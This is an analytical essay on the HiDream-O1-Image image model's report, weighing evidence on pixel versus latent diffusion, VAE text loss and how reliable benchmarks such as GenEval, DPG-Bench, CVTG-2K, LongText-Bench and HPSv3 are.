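They scored the results by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares a large set of generated pictures with real ones. An image-recognition network turns every picture into a list of numbers. If $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ are the averages of those lists for real and generated pictures, and $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ their covariances (how the numbers vary together), then

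$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\bigl(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\bigr).$$

A lower FID is better. Good ImageNet models score below 3, and a score in the hundreds means the images are unusable. FID doesn't measure how well images match their prompts, and it is a poor measure of how well a model renders lettering.

Li and He ran the same small transformer on two image sizes. They split each image into 256 tokens at either size, so only the amount of information per patch changed.

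| The network predicts | FID at 256 × 256 pixels (768 numbers per patch) | FID at 64 × 64 pixels (48 numbers per patch) |
|---|---|---|
| The clean picture | 8.62 | 3.55 |
| The noise | 372.38 | 3.63 |
| The direction between them | 96.53 | 3.46 |

What the model is trained to predict hardly matters with small patches, but with large ones, only predicting the clean picture works. This fits Li and He's argument that noise takes more capacity to represent than a picture. The transformer's internal vectors have 768 numbers, just enough to hold a patch of pure noise and nothing else.

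Two further tests support this explanation. Li and He forced each 768-number patch through a layer only 16 numbers wide, and the model that predicted clean pictures still worked. Widths from 32 to 512 improved its FID by up to about 1.3. They also varied the amount of noise in training, which earlier researchers had thought important for pixel models. The right amount improved the same model's FID from 14.44 to 8.62, but no amount brought the FID of the model that predicted directions below 96.

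This is good evidence for HiDream.ai's choice of target. It is not evidence against VAEs, because every model in the experiment works on pixels.

Diffusion models worked on pixels before latents, and the field switched in large part to reduce computation. In results Li and He collected for 512 × 512 images, the early pixel model ADM-G reaches an FID of 7.72 with 1,983 billion arithmetic operations per run of the network, while the latent model DiT-XL/2 reaches 3.04 with 525 billion. Hoogeboom, Mensink and colleagues made pixels competitive again in *Simpler Diffusion* (2025), reaching an FID of 1.48 with 653 billion operations. Their network starts from small patches and works at several scales. Li and He's largest model has a slightly worse FID of 1.78, but it uses 384 billion operations and has a much simpler design.

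The best latent model in the same collection still scores better, at 1.13. It also relies on a vision network pre-trained on other images, and JiT does not, so this comparison of finished models has the same weakness as HiDream.ai's.

### The same model trained on pixels and on latents

Jiang and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba, ran a version of the missing ablation on Z-Image. They trained its 6B transformer from scratch on more than 20 billion image–text pairs, once on latents and once on pixels, with the same text encoder, optimiser, batch size and learning rate. Both versions also used the same number of tokens per image. The latent version used FLUX.1's VAE, which shrinks each side of the image by a factor of eight, and Z-Image groups the latent into 2 × 2 blocks, so each token covers 16 × 16 pixels. The pixel version therefore used 16 × 16 patches.

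With the same compute budget, the latent version scored higher than the pixel version on GenEval and DPG-Bench throughout training. The pixel version's sample pictures also took longer to develop a coherent layout and recognisable objects.

The transformer did the same amount of computation per step in both versions, so the VAE's advantage must come from what the latents contain rather than from saving computation, the usual argument for VAEs. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a VAE has already learned which variations in an image matter, while a pixel model has to learn this at the same time as it learns to generate images.

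The result is evidence against the idea that generating pixels directly produces a better model for the same training effort, but it doesn't settle the question for HiDream-O1-Image. The latent version used a pretrained VAE, and the matched budget doesn't include the training of that VAE. The training recipe was Z-Image's, which was developed for latents. The images were no larger than 512 × 512, where fine detail matters least, and neither benchmark focuses on text in images.

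HiDream.ai also added LPIPS and DINO losses, which Jiang and colleagues don't mention using. Black Forest Labs explains that developers train VAEs with similar perceptual losses. HiDream.ai may therefore have recovered part of a VAE's benefit by applying such losses to the generator itself, though nobody has tested how much.

### Converting finished models to pixels

Jiang and colleagues did measure lettering in a later experiment, where they converted finished latent models to generate pixels directly. They kept the transformer's weights, replaced its image input and output layers, and continued training on an equal mix of real images and images from the original model. One of the models was FLUX.2 [klein], a smaller relative of FLUX.2 [dev]. Black Forest Labs says all FLUX.2 models use the same VAE, so converting [klein] is the closest anyone has come to removing the VAE from FLUX.2 [dev].

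The table gives LongText-Bench scores for the original prompts, without rewriting. The last column gives scores for earlier conversions of the same models by other researchers (L2P for Z-Image and AsymFlow for FLUX.2 [klein]).

| Model | Original, on latents | Converted by Jiang and colleagues | Earlier conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image | 0.933 | 0.925 | 0.780 |
| Z-Image-Turbo, 4 steps | 0.864 | 0.873 | – |
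| FLUX.2 [klein] base | 0.546 | 0.663 | 0.450 |
| FLUX.2 [klein], 4 steps | 0.476 | 0.611 | – |

FLUX.2 [klein] improved considerably and Z-Image barely changed. Both earlier conversions made lettering worse. Removing the VAE evidently doesn't improve lettering by itself.

Even the gain for FLUX.2 [klein] may come partly or entirely from new training pictures rather than from generating pixels directly, because the converted model received extra training on selected real pictures and the original did not. In their work on Z-Image, Jiang and colleagues found that malformed letters persisted when they used only the original model's pictures, and that adding real ones corrected them. A fair control would give the latent model the same extra training.

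The conversion had a clearer effect on speed. Z-Image took 20.12 seconds to make a 1,024 × 1,024 picture on an Nvidia H800, and its pixel version took 4.56 seconds. Removing the VAE accounts for a speed-up of only 1.10 times. Most of the speed-up comes from using patches 32 pixels wide, which cut the number of tokens to a quarter with little loss of quality. The patch size had to increase in stages, because going straight from latents to 32-pixel patches produced visible flaws. At 64 pixels, the detail deteriorated.

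Jiang and colleagues conclude that developers should pre-train on latents and switch to pixels near the end. HiDream.ai trained its model on pixels from the first stage. If the finding applies to that model, the company could have reached the same quality with less training.

### How much lettering a VAE loses

HiDream.ai's explanation depends on the VAE destroying detail that the generator needs. Researchers can measure this loss without generating any images, by using the VAE to compress and expand a real picture containing text and then checking whether a text-recognition program can still read the text.

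In *TokBench*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025) did this with 6,000 pictures containing about 76,000 pieces of text. For comparison, they also shrank each picture to the test size and enlarged it again without a VAE. At 1,024 × 1,024, the program read 95% of the smallest text correctly after resizing alone, 84% after FLUX.1's VAE and only 31% after the VAE of SDXL, an older open model. At 256 × 256, the figure for FLUX.1's VAE fell to 51%, against 86% for resizing alone. The criticism of VAEs was therefore well founded for older models and still applies to very small text.

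FLUX.2's VAE came out later. Zhang, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report*, tested it on about 3,000 crops from books, slides, newspapers and other documents. Each crop is 256 × 256 pixels and holds 200 to 600 characters, with English letters about 10 pixels high, which is denser than most posters. The score for a crop is

$$1-\frac{\text{edits needed to turn one reading into the other}}{\text{length of the longer reading}},$$

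where the program reads the crop before and after compression. One wrong letter in a six-letter word costs a sixth. FLUX.2's VAE averages 0.954, FLUX.1's 0.955 and the original Qwen-Image's 0.907. Zhang and colleagues were presenting a competing VAE, which scores 0.962, so they had no motive to flatter FLUX.2.

The VAE's loss of under 5% on such dense text can't explain most of FLUX.2 [dev]'s difficulty with rendering Chinese. In HiDream.ai's tables, FLUX.2 [dev] scores 0.757 on the Chinese half of LongText-Bench, while Qwen-Image, whose VAE loses about twice as much text, scores 0.946. HiDream-O1-Image's large lead over FLUX.2 [dev] in Chinese must therefore come mainly from other differences. In English the lead is only 0.016, which the VAE or almost any other difference could explain.

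These tests probably understate the harm somewhat. They use latents made from real pictures, whereas a generator's latents contain small errors that the decoder may turn into broken strokes. Jiang and colleagues say this mismatch is one cause of smoothed textures and distorted colours.

### Better latents

VAEs have also improved in ways that make generators easier to train. Zhang and colleagues trained similar generators on the latents of many VAEs for the same number of passes through ImageNet. The FID was 25.41 with FLUX.1's latents and 10.61 with FLUX.2's. FLUX.2's VAE also reconstructs photographs more accurately, partly because it compresses less. It keeps 128 numbers for each block of 16 × 16 pixels, which is a sixth of the original data, while FLUX.1's keeps a twelfth.

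Making latents easier to learn can reduce legibility. VA-VAE, a research model, has an FID of 6.03 in that test, better than FLUX.2's VAE, but scores only 0.349 on the document crops. FLUX.2's VAE avoids most of this trade-off, so HiDream.ai's criticism applies to it much less strongly.

*i1* (2026), which describes an open recipe for text-to-image models, compares VAEs by the final generated images. FLUX.2's VAE had the most balanced results. With it, the model scored 84.66 on DPG-Bench and 0.211 on LongText-Bench, against 83.29 and 0.266 with Qwen-Image's VAE. FLUX.2's VAE therefore produced worse lettering here, although it preserved text better in Zhang and colleagues' test. FLUX.2 [dev] uses the same VAE and scores 0.963 on LongText-Bench in English. Any limit the VAE sets on lettering is far above what many models achieve, and below that limit training matters more than the choice of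 VAE.

In their survey, Yan and colleagues expect latent models to remain more efficient for general use, but they think pixel models could eventually reach higher quality. If so, generating pixels directly would be most useful for tiny lettering and fine texture at high resolution, which the matched experiment on Z-Image did not cover.

### From 8 billion parameters to more than 200 billion

HiDream.ai systematically compares versions of its own design only by size. Cai and colleagues say the 200B+ model, HiDream-O1-Image-Pro, validates the "scaling laws" of their approach.

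| Test | 8B | 200B+ |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| DPG-Bench | 89.83 | 90.30 |
| HPSv3 | 10.37 | 10.47 |
| CVTG-2K, word accuracy | 0.913 | 0.922 |
| LongText-Bench, English | 0.979 | 0.982 |
| LongText-Bench, Chinese | 0.978 | 0.980 |
| ImgEdit (editing) | 4.14 | 4.51 |
| UniSubject, 2–3 subjects | 7.95 | 8.50 |

The design still works at this size, but the text-to-image gains are slight. On CVTG-2K, the share of words the model gets wrong falls from 8.7% to 7.8%. Some component scores drop, such as the DPG-Bench score for relations between objects, which falls from 92.88 to 90.82.

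The gains are larger in editing and in UniSubject, HiDream.ai's own test of placing given people and objects in new scenes. But the editing benchmark ImgEdit averages nine kinds of edit, and about two-thirds of the total gain comes from one of them, extracting an object from a picture, where the score rises from 2.05 to 4.35. The 8B model may have been particularly weak at that task, and better training data might also have fixed this.

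A scaling law is a formula that predicts how a model's error falls as its size, data or compute grows. Researchers fit it to many training runs, and two models are too few to fit one. Cai and colleagues also don't say what weights the larger model started from, or whether it trained on the same data for as long, so readers can't use the table to separate the effect of size from the effect of training.

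Li and He's series is smaller but more orderly, with nearly the same recipe at every size. On 512 × 512 images, FID improves from 4.02 to 2.53, 1.94 and then 1.78 as JiT grows from 133 million to about 2 billion parameters. Pixel transformers get better with size in that range, with diminishing returns by the end.

Neither series includes latent models trained alongside the pixel models at the same sizes. Latent models also improve as they grow, so HiDream.ai's two results are consistent with pixel models scaling better than latent models, equally well or worse.

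## Tests of whether the image matches the prompt

Only two of HiDream.ai's five benchmarks, GenEval and DPG-Bench, test how well an image matches its prompt. HiDream-O1-Image scores higher than FLUX.2 [dev] on both, but its whole lead on GenEval comes from one skill, placing two objects in the right position relative to each other.

### GenEval

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) is a benchmark built around object detectors, programs that find the objects in a picture and draw a box around each one. According to *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025), an audit of GenEval, the original benchmark has 553 short prompts, such as "a dining table", in six categories. The objects come from COCO, a widely used collection of labelled photographs. The prompts use ten colours, counts from two to four, and four positions (above, under, left of and right of).

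The official procedure generates four pictures for each prompt and marks each one as a pass or a fail, according to *Infinity and Beyond* (2025), a study that used it. A detector trained on COCO lists the objects in each picture. For a colour prompt, the program hides the background inside the object's box and uses CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to identify the colour. For a position prompt, it compares the coordinates of the two objects' boxes, which must be far enough apart and not overlap too much.

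Each overall score in HiDream.ai's table is the average of the six category scores, so it is easy to see which categories cause the gap.

| GenEval category | HiDream-O1-Image | FLUX.2 [dev] | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Two objects | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Counting | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0 |
| Colour | 0.89 | 0.93 | −0.007 |
| Position | 0.93 | 0.73 | +0.033 |
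| Colours of two objects | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0 |
| Overall | 0.90 | 0.87 | +0.027 |

The margin is (0.20 − 0.04)/6 ≈ 0.027. Without the position category, FLUX.2 [dev] would be slightly ahead, by 0.898 to 0.890.

HiDream.ai gives no error bars, but a rough calculation shows how much chance could matter. A pass rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent pictures has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

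If the categories are about equal in size and HiDream.ai followed the official procedure, each category has about 92 prompts and 369 pictures. The four pictures for one prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so the effective sample size is between 92 and 369. The standard error of the difference in position scores is then between 0.027 and 0.053, and a gap of 0.20 is too large to be luck. The colour gap of 0.04 is only one or two standard errors and could well be luck. The overall gap is between 1.5 and 2.9 standard errors, which is borderline.

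Noise also varies from model to model. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026), which used a different automatic score and four pictures per prompt, estimated a standard error of 0.6 points for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 1.2 points for FLUX.2 [klein].

### Correct pictures that fail

When GenEval came out, its judge agreed with people on 83% of pictures, and on 91% of those where the human judges were unanimous. To check whether this still held, Kamath and colleagues collected 23,226 human judgments, three per picture, on pictures from eight models. They tested most of the models twice, once with the original prompts and once with longer versions written by a language model. The table shows the percentage of pictures from five of the models that passed.

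| Model | Original prompts: GenEval | Original prompts: people | Rewritten prompts: GenEval | Rewritten prompts: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | – | – |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 62.9 | 73.1 | 79.6 | 95.3 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 86.1 | 95.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 87.2 | 94.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 96.7 |

GenEval's scores nearly match human judgments for the oldest model but differ from them by 17.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift, because image models have changed while the scoring method has stayed the same. GenEval's detector was trained on COCO, whose photographs usually show dining tables from above, with chairs or people around them. When Bagel generated a dining table that looked different, the detector labelled it a bench and the image failed.

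The drift also changes the ranking. With rewritten prompts, Qwen-Image has the highest GenEval score of the four newer models but the lowest score from people. The four models' scores span 7.6 points on GenEval but only 1.9 in the human judgments. HiDream-O1-Image's lead of 2.7 points is therefore weak evidence of which model people would find more accurate.

Position is one of the judge's weak categories. Kamath and colleagues give the example of a suitcase under a table. The table's box runs from the tabletop to the feet, so a suitcase standing between the legs is mostly inside it. The boxes overlap so much that the judge is likely to fail a correct picture. This favors a model that draws objects flat and well apart over one that draws the same scene in depth. Some of FLUX.2 [dev]'s position failures may be of this kind, but HiDream.ai hasn't published the pictures needed to check.

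*EPIC* (2026), which describes a method for correcting pictures during generation, suggests how common false failures can be. GenEval's judge failed 227 of the method's pictures, but GPT-5.5, a much newer model, passed 190 of them (83.7%). If that share held for both models here, the position gap would shrink from 0.20 to about 0.03. The share for these two models is probably lower, because EPIC's method had already fixed many real mistakes. GPT-5.5 also reviewed only the failures, so the check couldn't find pictures that GenEval's judge had wrongly passed.

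The benchmark still separates weak models from strong ones, and people also rated Stable Diffusion 2.1 far below the newer models. Drift doesn't necessarily favour HiDream-O1-Image, since the judge may score both models too low. Kamath and colleagues tested neither model, so the size and direction of any bias between the two are unknown.

Kamath and colleagues also built a replacement, GenEval 2. It has 800 prompts with three to ten elements each, such as "seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants". Half of its 40 objects come from outside COCO, and counts go up to seven. In the human evaluation, the best model got every element right for only 35.8% of prompts, which leaves far more room to tell good models apart.

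Soft-TIFA, the automatic judge for GenEval 2, uses a vision-language model to check each element of the prompt separately and combines the answers. It distinguished correct from incorrect pictures better than a method that uses one question about the whole prompt (94.5% against 92.4% on AUROC, where 50% is guessing). The vision-language model is Qwen3-VL-8B, from which HiDream.ai also built HiDream-O1-Image. A comparison with FLUX.2 [dev] should therefore use a second judge, in case Qwen3-VL-8B and HiDream-O1-Image share weaknesses. HiDream.ai's report includes results for the original GenEval but not for GenEval 2, which came out almost five months before the report.

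### How training can raise the position score

Cai and colleagues attribute their results on these benchmarks to the shared token space, which they say avoids a "semantic gap" between the text encoder and the image generator. The results of a smaller model with the conventional design cast doubt on that explanation.

*Mage-Flow* (2026), a report from Microsoft, describes a 4B image model with a VAE and a separate text encoder. The model scores 0.90 overall on GenEval and 0.93 on position, the same as HiDream-O1-Image. Before reinforcement learning, it scored 0.79 and 0.63. Reinforcement learning rewarded legible text, attractive pictures and accurate content, with a language model checking the content through questions about spatial relations, counts and attributes. Cai and colleagues also rewarded their model for following instructions. Reinforcement learning could therefore explain HiDream-O1-Image's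 high position score even if the shared token space contributed nothing, and HiDream.ai hasn't published scores from before that stage.

Such gains don't always carry over to other tests. Mage-Flow's DPG-Bench score rose only from 86.26 to 86.49, although its relations component rose from 88.33 to 91.17. *dFlowGRPO* (2026) used GenEval itself as the training reward, and the model's DPG-Bench score went from 77.95 to 77.86. The paper suggests that DPG-Bench's prompts are longer and more complex than those used in training.

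A related worry is that training material may overlap with test material. The Mage-Flow team compared its training images with a set of benchmark images and removed matches. Cai and colleagues describe how they removed duplicates within their own collection but don't mention comparing it with benchmarks. This gap in the documentation is not evidence of cheating.

### DPG-Bench

DPG-Bench has 1,065 long prompts, each with many requirements (*Nucleus-Image*, 2026). A model answers questions about each picture, so the benchmark can cover materials, styles and actions that GenEval's detector can't handle. A made-up prompt of this kind might read, "A watercolour of a dented green kettle on a wooden stove. Steam curls from its spout towards a shelf with three blue cups, and a grey cat sleeps on the floor below." The questions would include whether there is a kettle (an entity), whether it is dented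 (an attribute), whether it is on the stove (a relation) and whether the whole picture is a watercolour (a global property).

| DPG-Bench category | HiDream-O1-Image | FLUX.2 [dev] | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 95.15 | 92.20 | +2.95 |
| Entity | 92.32 | 91.36 | +0.96 |
| Attribute | 93.74 | 93.28 | +0.46 |
| Relation | 92.88 | 93.52 | −0.64 |
| Other | 90.25 | 89.72 | +0.53 |
| Overall | 89.83 | 87.57 | +2.26 |

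The overall score can't be an average of the category scores, because for both models it is lower than all of them. Tests of this type often give no credit for a detail when its object is missing. If the image has no kettle, for example, the question about the kettle's dent also counts as failed. That would lower the overall score without changing the category scores. Because the overall score isn't an average, the 2.26-point lead can't be split by category as neatly as the lead on GenEval.

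The largest difference is in the global category, but it is also the least reliable. HiDream.ai's table gives the older FLUX.1 [dev] a global score of 74.35, while *Forge-and-Quench* (2026) gives it 82.67. The two sources report almost the same overall score for the model (83.84 and 83.66).

FLUX.2 [dev]'s lead on relations looks odd next to its much lower position score on GenEval, but the lead is just 0.64 points, and the category may not be sensitive enough for that difference to mean much. *Revisiting Classifier-Free Guidance Methods in Latent Diffusion Models* (2026) tested a 4B version of FLUX.2 [klein] with guidance switched off. The overall score was 73.22, almost ten points below the 83.02 in Mage-Flow's table, but the relations score was 91.80, slightly above Mage-Flow's 91.23.

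The overall lead on DPG-Bench is better evidence for HiDream-O1-Image than its lead on GenEval. It doesn't depend on a single category, and it is much larger than the 0.18-point difference between the two published scores for FLUX.1 [dev]. However, both leads are meaningful only if the two models were run under comparable conditions.

### High scores and human preference

Both benchmarks leave little room for higher scores. On GenEval, HiDream-O1-Image and FLUX.2 [dev] both score 1.00 for one object and 0.99 for two. On DPG-Bench, several recent models score within two points of each other, including Nucleus-Image (88.79) and Qwen-Image (88.32).

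*Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a report on another open image model, argues that GenEval and DPG-Bench no longer track quality. Its developers compared six models' scores on the two benchmarks with their ratings on LMArena, a public site where people vote between pictures. GPT-Image-2 had the highest LMArena rating but was in the middle on both benchmarks. One of the developers' own experimental versions scored 0.92 on GenEval, while the better model they released scored 0.85. They blame artificial prompts, scores near the maximum and test material that has leaked into training data. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) repeats the argument and treats both as "legacy diagnostic benchmarks".

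Developers whose released model has a modest GenEval score have a reason to play down the benchmark, and six models are a small sample. But HiDream.ai's own tables show the same anomaly, with GPT Image 2 scoring 85.98 on DPG-Bench, below Qwen-Image and FLUX.2 [dev] and barely above the 6B Z-Image-Turbo.

Votes and prompt-matching tests also measure different things. People may prefer a beautiful picture even if the cup is on the wrong side of the kettle, but that picture should still fail GenEval. A mismatch between votes and benchmark scores therefore doesn't prove that the benchmarks are wrong about accuracy. The human judgments in *GenEval 2* are stronger evidence on that point, because the annotators judged separately whether the picture matched the prompt.

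### Where FLUX.2 [dev]'s scores came from

Neither the technical report nor the *HiDream-O1-Image* model card says who ran FLUX.2 [dev] on these benchmarks. The report's table cites Black Forest Labs' launch announcement next to the model's name, but the citation is for the model, not its scores.

Mage-Flow's tables, published two months later, contain the same seven GenEval numbers and the same six DPG-Bench numbers for FLUX.2 [dev], the latter matching to two decimal places. Image generation starts from random noise, so two separate test runs would almost never match this closely. Either one team copied from the other or both took the numbers from the same source.

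A shared earlier source seems more likely. Mage-Flow's tables include HiDream.ai's older model, HiDream-I1, but not HiDream-O1-Image, which would be strange if the team had worked from the HiDream-O1-Image report. The GenEval scores that HiDream.ai lists for "Nano Banana 2.0" also appear in Mage-Flow under "Nano-Banana-Pro", a different Google model, which suggests that someone copied the row carelessly. The source remains unidentified. *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) has many of the same older rows, but it isn't the source because it has none for FLUX.2 [dev].

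Papers in this field often reprint each other's scores. The row for FLUX.1 [dev] is identical in the LongCat-Image, HiDream.ai and Mage-Flow tables. Reprinting saves computing power, but a table can then combine results from different software, settings and prompts. Teams that don't reuse the same scores can report different ones. *WeLM-Image* (2026), for example, lists FLUX.2 [dev] at 0.849 for word accuracy on CVTG-2K, while HiDream.ai lists 0.893.

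HiDream.ai also doesn't give the settings behind FLUX.2 [dev]'s scores, such as the number of steps, the guidance strength or the image size. Mage-Flow lists 50 steps and gives an image size of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels for all its results. The reprinted rows make it doubtful that this size applies to every model.

Settings can change a score by far more than the 0.027 gap. In *Images Talk Back* (2026), FLUX.1 [dev] scored 0.36 on GenEval with its built-in guidance at 1.0, and 0.55 with another guidance method added. The usual published score is 0.66. Nothing suggests that settings lowered FLUX.2 [dev]'s score that much, since its 0.87 equals Qwen-Image's score and is among the highest for an open model. But a smaller effect would be enough to explain the gap, and the table would not show it.

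### Whether HiDream.ai rewrote the prompts

The prompt agent could greatly affect scores on both benchmarks. Kamath and colleagues found that rewriting prompts raised the GenEval scores of all six models they tested. The gains ranged from 5.8 points for Qwen-Image to 16.7 for FLUX.1 [dev], and even the smallest is more than twice HiDream-O1-Image's lead.

Rewriting prompts can improve the position score more than any other category. *PE-OPSD* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to rewrite GenEval's prompts for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The overall score rose from 0.628 to 0.743, and the position score rose from 0.223 to 0.603. The rewriter can turn a bare "under" into a full description of the layout, which is easier for an image model to follow. HiDream.ai's agent also plans the spatial layout, and HiDream-O1-Image's lead comes from the position category.

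HiDream.ai doesn't say in the report or on the model card whether the agent was on during the tests. The report suggests it may have been, since it defines the model's text input as the prompt "outputted by our Reasoning-Driven Prompt Agent". But the example commands on the model card send prompts straight to the image model, and the card recommends the agent for "intricate, reasoning-heavy requests", which suggests it may have been off for simple test prompts such as "a dining table".

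It is also unclear whether anyone rewrote the prompts for FLUX.2 [dev], which has its own prompt-rewriting option. The other rows in HiDream.ai's table may mix scores obtained with and without rewriting. Qwen-Image's 0.87 matches the 87.2 that Kamath and colleagues measured with rewriting, not the 81.4 they measured without it. FLUX.1 [dev]'s 0.66 is much closer to their result without rewriting (62.9) than to their result with it (79.6).

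If HiDream.ai used the agent only for its own model and gave FLUX.2 [dev] the original prompts, rewriting could account for the entire GenEval lead and perhaps the DPG-Bench lead. If both models received the original prompts, the position score would be impressive for an 8B model. Both models' weights are available for download, so researchers could test this directly by generating 2,212 images per model for each version of the GenEval prompts.

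## Tests of rendered text and predicted preference

Of the other three benchmarks in HiDream.ai's tables, CVTG-2K and LongText-Bench measure how much of the requested text a program can read in the finished picture, and HPSv3 predicts how much people would like the picture. HiDream-O1-Image's lead over FLUX.2 [dev] is small for English text but large for Chinese text and predicted preference.

### Several texts in one picture

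Tai, Du and colleagues (2025) introduced CVTG-2K in *Investigating Text Insulation and Attention Mechanisms for Complex Visual Text Generation*. OpenAI's o1-mini generated its 2,000 English prompts, each of which specifies two to five separate texts in one scene. One describes a travel brochure with a title, destination, package deal, price tag and contact line. On average, a prompt contains about eight words to render, and half of the prompts also specify the size, colour or font of the lettering.

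A character-recognition (OCR) program, PP-OCRv4, lists the words it can read in the picture. Word accuracy is the share of requested words that appear exactly on the list, ignoring capitals. A second score, labeled edit similarity in the table below, gives partial credit. It compares each requested word with the closest word on the list and deducts a share for every wrong letter, as in the test of VAEs on document crops. If "Explore Now" comes out as "Explone Now", word accuracy is 0.5 and edit similarity is (6/7 + 1)/2 ≈ 0.93. A third score uses CLIP to measure how well the whole picture matches the whole prompt.

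| CVTG-2K | HiDream-O1-Image | FLUX.2 [dev] | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word accuracy, 2 texts | 0.9085 | 0.9261 | −0.0176 |
| Word accuracy, 3 texts | 0.9159 | 0.8897 | +0.0262 |
| Word accuracy, 4 texts | 0.9216 | 0.8995 | +0.0221 |
| Word accuracy, 5 texts | 0.9015 | 0.8732 | +0.0283 |
| Word accuracy, all | 0.9128 | 0.8926 | +0.0202 |
| Edit similarity | 0.9561 | 0.9475 | +0.0086 |
| CLIP score | 0.8076 | 0.8104 | −0.0028 |

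The benchmark's prompts call for about 16,200 words, and FLUX.2 [dev] gets about 330 more of them wrong than HiDream-O1-Image does. The gap is about six standard errors if each word is treated as an independent trial. Words in the same picture tend to be right or wrong together, however, and treating each picture as a single trial reduces the gap to about two standard errors. It is therefore probably not due to chance, but differences in settings could still explain it. *WeLM-Image* reports 0.849 for FLUX.2 [dev], which differs from HiDream.ai's figure for the same model by more than twice the gap between the two models.

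FLUX.2 [dev]'s lead with two texts is between one and two standard errors, so it may be chance. The change in accuracy from two texts to five is more informative: FLUX.2 [dev] loses 0.053, while HiDream-O1-Image loses 0.007. The small CLIP lead means little, because CLIP had the weakest correlation with human rankings of image models among the six automatic scores that Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) tested in *HPSv3*.

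Word accuracy also leaves out much of what the prompts specify. It doesn't measure whether the price is on the price tag, or whether it is large and red. Extra text doesn't lower the score either, so a brochure with all the right words and a paragraph of nonsense underneath would get a perfect score. Yet Tai and colleagues list unrequested words and gibberish among the three main ways such pictures go wrong.

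HiDream-O1-Image also has close rivals that HiDream.ai's table omits. In figures that Tai and colleagues collected from earlier papers, Emu3.5 scores 0.9123 and GLM-Image 0.9116.

### Long passages in English and Chinese

Geng, Wang and colleagues at Tencent (2025) created LongText-Bench for *X-Omni*, their report on an image model of the same name. The benchmark has 160 prompts each in English and Chinese, covering eight settings such as signs, slides, web pages and dialogues. GPT-4o drafted the prompts and the researchers reviewed them. The longer English texts have 30 to 50 words, and the longer Chinese ones usually exceed 60 characters.

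Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, transcribes the text in four images for each prompt. The score, text accuracy, is roughly the share of the requested text that appears in the transcription. Geng and colleagues decided against edit distance because the model may transcribe blocks of text in a different order from the prompt.

| LongText-Bench | HiDream-O1-Image | FLUX.2 [dev] | Qwen-Image | GPT Image 1 |
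|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.979 | 0.963 | 0.943 | 0.956 |
| Chinese | 0.978 | 0.757 | 0.946 | 0.619 |

An English prompt contains 27 words on average, so FLUX.2 [dev] misses about one word per picture, and HiDream-O1-Image misses slightly more than one word every two pictures. Few users would notice the difference. In Chinese, FLUX.2 [dev] misses almost a quarter of the text, while HiDream-O1-Image misses about 2.2%. This is the most useful difference in HiDream.ai's tables for anyone who makes Chinese posters or packaging.

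When a model renders only Chinese text poorly, the developer's choice of training data is usually the reason. GPT Image 1, like FLUX.2 [dev], is weak only in Chinese, and Geng and colleagues made the Chinese version of X-Omni by adding Chinese material partway through reinforcement learning. HiDream.ai's earlier model, HiDream-I1, scored 0.024 in Chinese and 0.543 in English, so the company evidently made text rendering a priority between that model and HiDream-O1-Image.

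### Malformed letters

Both benchmarks depend on a machine reader, and machine readers often miss malformed characters. In *TextPecker*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested character-recognition programs and general vision-language models, including GPT-5, on generated text with missing, extra or distorted strokes. Almost none could reliably detect these flaws. They inferred the intended word from language patterns or skipped blurred areas.

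Suppose an image shows the word KETTLE with half the crossbar missing from one T. If a text-recognition program still reads "KETTLE", a score based on wrong letters is a perfect 1. Zhu and colleagues trained a model to mark malformed characters and added a second score, the share of characters that are well formed, which gives this word 5/6, or 0.83. They name CVTG-2K and LongText-Bench among the benchmarks whose results can be unreliable because such defects are missed.

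The problem is probably worse in Chinese, which has thousands of characters built from many strokes, so a character can be slightly wrong in far more ways. HiDream-O1-Image's score of 0.978 may therefore overstate how good its Chinese looks, but this can't plausibly account for its whole lead. That would require more than a fifth of the requested text to be malformed but still readable in HiDream-O1-Image's pictures, and none in FLUX.2 [dev]'s. The English leads are much less secure, because a small difference in the amount of malformed but readable text could reverse them. Zhu and colleagues didn't test either model.

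### Predicting what people prefer

HPSv3 predicts which of two pictures people would prefer for the same prompt, rather than checking a picture against a list of requirements. Ma and colleagues built it on Qwen2-VL-7B and trained it on 1.17 million human choices between such pairs. Between 9 and 19 annotators judged each pair, except for pairs taken from users' own choices on the image service Midjourney. The annotators considered beauty, fidelity to the prompt and overall coherence together.

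HPSv3 gives each picture a number $r$ with no fixed maximum. Only differences have a meaning. In the basic version of the model, the probability that people prefer picture 1 to picture 2 is

$$P(1 \succ 2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}.$$

The full version treats each score as uncertain and averages this formula over the likely values. The benchmark has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 in each of twelve categories.

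| HPSv3 category | HiDream-O1-Image | FLUX.2 [dev] | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 10.59 | 10.23 | +0.36 |
| Arts | 10.44 | 9.56 | +0.88 |
| Design | 10.29 | 8.80 | +1.49 |
| Architecture | 11.02 | 9.73 | +1.29 |
| Animals | 10.34 | 9.43 | +0.91 |
| Natural scenery | 10.37 | 9.21 | +1.16 |
| Transportation | 10.54 | 9.44 | +1.10 |
| Products | 10.50 | 8.93 | +1.57 |
| Plants | 10.38 | 9.23 | +1.15 |
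| Food | 10.85 | 9.82 | +1.03 |
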